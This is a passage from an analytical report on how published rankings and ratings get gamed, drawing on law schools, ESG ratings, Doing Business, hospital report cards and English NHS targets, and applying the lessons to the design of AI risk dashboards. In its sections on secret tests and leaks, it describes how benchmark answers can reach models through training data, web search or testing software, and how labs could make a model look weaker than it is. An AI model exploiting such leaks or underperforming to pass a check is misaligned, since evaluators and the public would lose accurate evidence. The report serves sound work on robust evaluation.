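Limits on timing have similar loopholes. Also on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. From then on, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A 14-day wait is hard to misreport, but labs often make several versions from one pretrained model. If a later version doesn't count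 as new, its developer can use it without waiting.

All these checks require someone inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have access similar to an employee's and could test unreleased models. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that such access produces useful results.

METR's recent study of Anthropic illustrates the difficulty. METR saw internal data and published a graph of the company's capability index, but Anthropic let it share almost none of the underlying evidence. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the graph with different trend lines. One version had a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and it also fitted the points quite well. Outsiders could judge between these readings only if an evaluator's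 agreement with the company let it publish the data as well as its conclusions.

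## What the cases share, where they differ and which designs resist gaming

The table compares the eight scores. In the last column, an independent outcome is a result, measured by someone other than the publisher, that shows whether what the score is meant to measure improved.

| Score | What it measured | Who acted on it | Documented response | Main distortion | Independent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
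| *U.S. News* law school rankings | Reputation, admissions, spending, jobs | Applicants, deans, trustees | Scholarship money went to applicants with high test scores | Schools moved weaker students to routes that did not count | None for teaching |
| KLD environmental ratings | Harm and good practice at companies | Investors, managers | Poorly rated firms cut emissions | Credit for programmes with no visible effect on pollution | Toxic releases that plants must report |
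| *Doing Business* | Business law on paper | Governments | Reforms chosen for their effect on rank | Bank staff altered figures | Surveys of firms |
| LMArena | Voters' preferences | Developers, investors | Developers tested many versions privately | A high score for a version the public did not get | None |
| CAIS and Concordia risk indices | Model behaviour, dangerous abilities | Nobody on record | None on record | A good average can hide a dangerous result | None |
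| METR and Epoch trend lines | Length of tasks, results on many benchmarks | Forecasters, campaigners | Revised forecasts | Readers extended a software result to all work | Partial: labs' data on their own work |
| AI Safety Index and Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company policies and disclosure | Companies, legislators | More survey answers; disclosure rose, then fell | Credit for documents more than conduct | None |
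| Pretraining loss as a limit | Prediction of text | Nobody yet | None yet | Labs could make a strong model look weak | Partial: capability tests |

The clearest responses came where a bad score had consequences for someone and was easy to improve. Polluting firms cut emissions when they could do so easily, governments shortened registration procedures, and AI companies answered a survey. Harder changes, such as human trials of dangerous capabilities, mostly did not happen.

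Several scores produced both improvement and distortion. The distortion usually involved something the scored party controlled, such as which students a law school counted or which version of a chatbot Meta entered. In *Doing Business*, the publisher's own staff also introduced distortion.

Only KLD and *Doing Business* had an outcome that researchers could follow once people were responding to the score. Plants reported lower emissions in the KLD case, but firms' dealings with officials did not reliably change in the *Doing Business* case. KLD's concerns mostly recorded harm that had already happened, while *Doing Business* could give a government points for a law that its officials ignored. None of the AI scores has a comparable outcome for safety, so nobody can yet say whether any of them has made AI safer.

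### Two hospital scores with outcomes to check

Health care fills part of this gap, because researchers can see what happens to patients. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared patients in these two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

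Surgeons choose whom to operate on, so a falling death rate among bypass patients could mean better surgery or healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed everyone on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, who went to hospital with a heart attack. That gave them 1.77 million patients whom hospitals could not easily turn away.

Bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4–5% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere, judging by their hospital use in the previous year, but heart attack patients as a whole did not. Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, which alone would have looked like a success. But among heart attack patients who had been hospitalized the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by 2.3 percentage points, against an average of 9.4%. Healthier patients had more bypasses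 and gained little from them.

Surgeons can lower their death rates by choosing healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 50 patients with a 1% risk of death and 50 with a 5% risk, for an expected death rate of 3%. If the surgeon replaces 25 of the sicker patients with healthier ones, the expected rate falls to 2% with no change in skill. New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out.

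Only two states published these report cards, so something else that happened there could explain part of the result. But the harm to sicker patients persisted when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with their neighbours, and when they allowed for earlier trends. Their data cover four years at most, which is too short to see weak surgeons leave or improve. The researchers also found a benefit, as teaching hospitals treated a growing share of the sickest patients.

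One proposal is to report on everyone who has an illness, rather than only those who get an operation. An AI dashboard could similarly test every model a company has released, instead of only the ones the company enters.

English hospital targets produced larger improvements but also more blatant gaming. From 2001 the government published star ratings for the trusts that run public hospitals and ambulance services, and managers of poorly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that ambulance trusts had been required since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. The target stayed the same, but after it became important for the star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

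Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so England can be compared with them. Most of the AI scores lack such a comparison. By March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some of the reported improvement was false. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

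Emergency departments give a rough idea of how much of a reported improvement was real. Officially, the share of patients who spent less than four hours there rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05. In patient surveys, it rose from 69% to 77% over about the same period. Taken at face value, the surveys confirm 8 of the 19 percentage points of the official increase, though patients may misjudge how long they waited and the surveys may not be strictly comparable.

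### Ranks, bands and pass marks

A ranking gives every competitor a different place even if they are equally good. In 1996 the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter warned about this in a paper on league tables of schools and hospitals. *Turning the tables* lists uncertainty in the ranks among their concerns, along with gaming and unwarranted conclusions from small changes. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2014) gives an example of 266 English schools, about half of which had margins of error that included the average after adjustment for pupils' earlier results and backgrounds.

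Parents have a harder problem, because they need to know how a school will perform several years from now. Leckie and Goldstein (2009), in *The limitations of using school league tables to inform school choice*, found substantial uncertainty in such predictions. A business that picks an AI developer based on last year's model has a similar problem.

One remedy is to pull the ranks toward the middle to account for chance. Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009), in *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, calculated the expected rank of each of 13 Dutch fertility clinics after allowing for chance. The ranks then ran from 1.4 to 11.9 instead of 1 to 13, and some clinics were very similar. These ranks reflect the uncertainty better, but few newspaper readers will know how to interpret a rank of 4.7.

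Bands are easier to read than ranks, and they stop a company from celebrating a rise from sixth to fifth, but they don't remove the noise. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) cites simulations in which about 30% of American hospitals would change their star rating from one year to the next by chance. It also describes a British stroke rating that gives 100 points if the typical patient gets clot-dissolving treatment in under 30 minutes, and 90 points for 30 to 40 minutes. A two-second difference can therefore lower a hospital's score by ten points. The paper proposes reducing the points gradually from 100 at 30 minutes to 90 at 40, so that 37 minutes earns 93.

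Cut-offs also change where people put their effort. English ambulance response times bunched just below the eight-minute cut-off. *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004* criticises cut-offs for creating a "sanctuary" for hospitals above them and "alarm" in those below.

A cut-off makes most sense where it marks a real difference. FAR.AI's minimum standard, for example, is based on whether a model withstands attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Where a cut-off would not mark a real difference, a publisher could name only groups that stay the same when it reruns the calculation. *Measuring Quality of Public Hospitals in Croatia Using a Multi-Criteria Approach* describes a report that named only the best 40% of hospitals, a group that was generally stable across 100,000 simulations. Every hospital received its own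 position privately. The weak hospitals therefore escaped publicity, which is a serious drawback if shame is what makes companies improve.

### Showing uncertainty

In September 2026, LMArena's top two models were two points apart, with margins of error of 5 and 4 points. If these are 95% margins and the errors are independent, the leader had about a 73% chance of really being ahead. Even a true two-point lead would mean voters preferred the leader over the runner-up in 50.3% of their matchups.

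Many evaluators don't report how uncertain their results are. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed hiring-fairness evaluations of AI and found that 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability. Newer reporting standards are stricter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, requires a measure of uncertainty as a minimum and the number of test runs for full credit. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for an explanation of how uncertainty enters any comparison between models and what evidence would disprove a claimed trend.

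*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* points out that margins of error on scores are not enough for a ranked list, because they reveal little about how uncertain the ranks are. A publisher can estimate that uncertainty by simulation, drawing a new score for each model from that model's error distribution, ranking the results, and repeating this thousands of times. If a model lands between second and sixth in 95% of the runs, the page can print "2nd–6th". The Swedish Knee Arthroplasty Register already publishes information on rank uncertainty.

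Publishers can admit uncertainty by giving a numerical range and lose little of their readers' trust, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In four online experiments, 4,249 people read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw the figure alone, while others also saw a range or a sentence warning that the true number could be higher or lower.

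| | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The effects are in standard deviations, so giving a range reduced trust only slightly. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website each saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made no detectable difference to trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for COVID-19 figures, with 10,519 participants.

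When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a number, readers thought the number about equally uncertain. They had noticed the range but took little from its width. Some readers may also find ranges confusing. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups on breast screening in which a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust.

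Ranges therefore help the publisher be honest more than they help readers understand the results. A dashboard should also state the conclusion in words, such as "too close to separate". The experiments suggest that this wording will lower readers' trust in the number, which is appropriate for a two-point lead.

### Capability, safeguards and averages

Separate columns for capability and safeguards let readers see which one changed a risk score, and they make it harder for a developer to present a more capable model as a safer one. They take almost no extra work, since the publisher already has both sets of results. But harm depends on both, so readers have to combine them themselves. A third column could give a combined figure, as Concordia's index does, as long as the other two stay visible.

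Averages across different risks need stricter limits because they can hide a failure in one area. Bevan and Hood report that English star ratings were unrelated to the quality of adult critical care, and that a three-star trust could contain "a scandalously poor clinical service". Similarly, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index rose despite its weaker pledge on pausing.

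A dashboard can set floors (minimum scores), so that a model that fails a test of whether it helps with biological weapons can't get a good overall rating, however well it scores on honesty. But each floor means that one imperfect test can rule out a good rating. If six floors each have a 5% chance of failing a sound model by mistake, about 26% of sound models will fail at least one. Requiring a second failure on a fresh set of questions would cut this to about 1.5% if the errors are independent, but it would also let through some models with a real weakness. Two or three floors for the gravest risks are easier to defend than a dozen.

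Some averaging is useful, because single tests are often too noisy to rank anyone. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quality Indicators* uses a measure called rankability, the share of the differences between hospitals that is not due to chance:

rankability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Rankability is the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences rather than measurement error. One convention treats anything below 50% as low and anything above 75% as high. Suppose models' true resistance to jailbreaks has a variance of 16 and one test has an error variance of 16. Rankability is then 50%. Averaging four such tests with independent errors cuts the error variance to 4 and raises rankability to 80%. *Ranking hospital performance based on individual indicators* (Austin, Ceyisakar and colleagues, 2019) examines when combining weak indicators helps in this way.

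The calculation assumes that all four tests measure the same thing, so it supports averaging several tests of biological safeguards, but not averaging them with tests of honesty.

Dashboards also need a rule for missing results. Some schemes average whatever results are available, which can reward an organization for having fewer. Barclay and colleagues report that 87% of American specialty hospitals, which submit fewer measures, earned four or five stars in 2015, compared with 28% of all hospitals. The specialty hospitals may be better, but if an AI company declines a test that would make it look bad, the dashboard should show the result as missing rather than let the company's average rise.

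### The single number

Almost every flaw described so far gets worse when a publisher combines all its measures into one figure. Yet a single figure gets more attention, as the World Bank's staff recognized. If a dashboard has no headline figure, a journalist or a company's marketing department will probably supply one, possibly the worst available.

A publisher can choose a headline figure that is hard to misread, such as "Three of the twelve models helped with a biological attack after a known jailbreak." This count is short enough for a newspaper, identifies a specific fault that a developer can fix, and doesn't suggest that a good honesty score makes up for the failure. But it depends on which models the publisher tests, and it draws attention to the failures of companies that may have improved a great deal. It also leaves out risks that have no minimum standard. A composite score gives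 a broader view but hides more detail.

### Secret tests and private entries

Public test questions leak, and it is hard to establish how the leaks affect scores. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, audited nine set-ups on a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. For each, they checked three routes by which answers could reach the model: its training data, a search during the test, and the testing software. They could not confirm that any of the 27 routes was closed. They confirmed a leak through the testing software in four set-ups, though in one of these the confirmed leak was only in the past.

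Yang and colleagues also ran 40 web searches for 20 programming tasks from one well-known benchmark. The searches turned up a page linked to the task 35 times, and seven led directly to information about the solution. These results don't prove that models had cheated. GPT-4.1 identified a file that needed changing in 71% of 100 benchmark tasks and 61% of 100 similar tasks from elsewhere, but given the margin of error, the 10-point gap could be anywhere from −3 to +23 points.

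Held-out tests prevent most of these kinds of gaming, and rotating them limits the damage when one leaks. But outsiders cannot check a secret test, so it might contain wrong answers, favour one developer's style, or change between the evaluations of two models without anyone noticing.

Some of this conflict is about timing. Bevan and Hood propose that targets should be transparent in process and in retrospect, but not in real time. Drivers may know where a speed camera is, for example, but not whether it is switched on. The operators of an AI dashboard could publish their rules for writing and marking questions, let a few outside auditors see the current set, and release the questions when they retire them. They could also post a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions beforehand, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.

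Publishing test questions after they are retired is too late to help anyone who had to decide whether to release or buy a model. Auditors can help sooner, but the public has to trust them, and in a small field they may have worked for the companies involved. If an error could bar a model from sale, the developer should be entitled to have an outsider re-mark the model's failed answers.

If a secret test has a matching public version, outsiders can check for gaming by comparing each model's scores on the two. Suppose most models score 5 points higher on the public questions than on the secret ones, but one model scores 20 points higher. The usual 5-point gap is probably because the secret questions are slightly harder, but the other 15 points suggest that its developer trained on the public questions or very similar ones.

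The public set could also replace private entries, which caused the trouble on LMArena. Goldstein writes, however, that systems which report results privately, only to institutions and their supervisors, produce less gaming than public rankings and deal more directly with how to improve. Developers could therefore practise on the public set as often as they like, then enter one declared version, identical to the one they will release, for the secret test.

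Developers might refuse to take part on these terms. The publisher can still test a model once it is on sale, although the developer will see the questions if the model runs on the developer's servers.

### Weights and changes of method

Barclay and colleagues warn that different weights could give a hospital almost any rank. Publishing the weights lets outsiders challenge them, and a sensitivity analysis shows whether they affect the ranking. Barclay and colleagues also favor web pages where users can set their own weights and see the ranking change. On an AI risk dashboard, this would help a buyer who cares mainly about jailbreaks, but it would equally help a company find the one combination that puts it first. The page should therefore also show how many of the reasonable combinations give each model its rank.

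Hiding weights mostly protects measures that companies can fake. The objection to publishing them is that they show companies where points are easiest to gain, which the AI Safety Index avoids by leaving the weights to its reviewers. But if a developer can score well on a measure only by building a model that withstands attacks, it can do little harm by knowing the measure's weight.

Changes to the tests can look like changes in the models, much as new methods inflated India's rise in *Doing Business*. A dashboard can address this by scoring some models under both the old and new methods, publishing both results, and marking the break on every chart. This means paying to run old tests for longer. Keeping the old method forever would be worse, because models would get full marks on it and it would miss new dangers.

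### Counting incidents

Tests and policies are both proxies for whether AI systems cause harm, which is what a dashboard's readers care about. Incident counts are a closer measure of harm, as toxic releases were for KLD and heart failure was for the surgeons' report cards.

Incidents are much harder to count fairly than pounds of chemicals. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents in a year, but the first detects 80 and the second detects only 20. The second company will look four times as safe. Barclay and colleagues describe this problem in hospitals as surveillance bias, which arises when some organizations put more effort into collecting data than others. Companies with more users will also have more incidents, so the dashboard needs to show a rate as well as a total.

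Severe incidents are too rare to be used to rank companies. A company with none in a year could still have a true rate of almost three a year, because at that rate about 5% of years would have none. Incident figures can show whether tests predict ordinary harm, but they can't replace tests of rare and extreme harm, which need to identify the risk before the harm occurs. Incident figures would also require a legal duty to report and an independent source, such as a survey of users, to do what patient surveys did in England.

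### Who runs the dashboard

The World Bank and Arena both earned money from those they ranked. In England the conflict of interest was political, because the government published the waiting times and wanted them to fall. Bevan and Hood suspect that the government deliberately ignored gaming, and they found no systematic audit of the data. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

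Random checks deter false reporting at little cost. If auditors check a random fifth of a company's submissions and ten are false, there is an 89% chance that they check at least one of the ten. They may still miss the falsehood, so Bevan and Hood also favour visits, during which staff often tip off the inspectors.

Funding from foundations or a levy on all developers would make a publisher less dependent on any one company. The safeguards that investigators proposed for *Doing Business*, such as written procedures and private draft ranks, would also suit AI dashboards. However, a publisher that accepts neither money nor favours from the labs may get less access to unreleased models. Government funding could also compromise a publisher's independence, because a government may want its own country's developers to do well.

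### A possible dashboard page

The figures below are invented, and the ranges are 95% margins of error. The page opens with the sentence "One of three models gave usable help with a biological attack after a known jailbreak."

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in biology (0–100) | 82 (78–86) | 80 (75–85) | 51 (46–56) |
| Known attacks on biology safeguards | Withstood all | Failed 2 of 20, confirmed on retest | Withstood all |
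| Honest answers under pressure | 71% (66–76) | 73% (68–78) | 88% (84–92) |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% (3–5) | 3% (2–4) | 11% (9–13) |
| Serious incidents in the past year | 2 | Company does not report | 0 |

The dashboard includes a note that A and B are too close to separate on honesty, and it gives no overall rank. It links to retired questions, audit reports, results under older methods and the publisher's sources of income.

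The evidence for these features varies a good deal.

| Feature | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical ranges beside scores | Tested for trust, not for better decisions | Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues |
| Results under old and new methods | Tested by recalculation | *Doing Business* |
| Every released model tested, not only chosen ones | Problem demonstrated, remedy plausible | Surgeons' report cards |
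| One declared version on the secret test | Problem demonstrated, remedy plausible | LMArena |
| Random audits | Spot checks found errors; deterrence plausible | English hospitals |
| Incidents beside test results | Useful to researchers; effect on developers plausible | KLD, hospitals |
| Capability and safeguards in separate columns | Plausible | Comparison of the risk indices |
| A floor in place of an average | Plausible | Failures that averages hid |
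| A headline sentence in place of a rank | Plausible | Press coverage of ranks and grades |

Publishers could test the features meant for readers fairly quickly, using the BBC experiment as a model. They could randomly show visitors either this page or a ranked list, then ask which model they would trust with a particular job and why. With about 390 people seeing each version, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misreadings from 50% to 40%. The features meant for developers are harder to test because there are few developers. A publisher could add companies or tests in stages, in random order, and check whether conduct changes first where scoring starts first.
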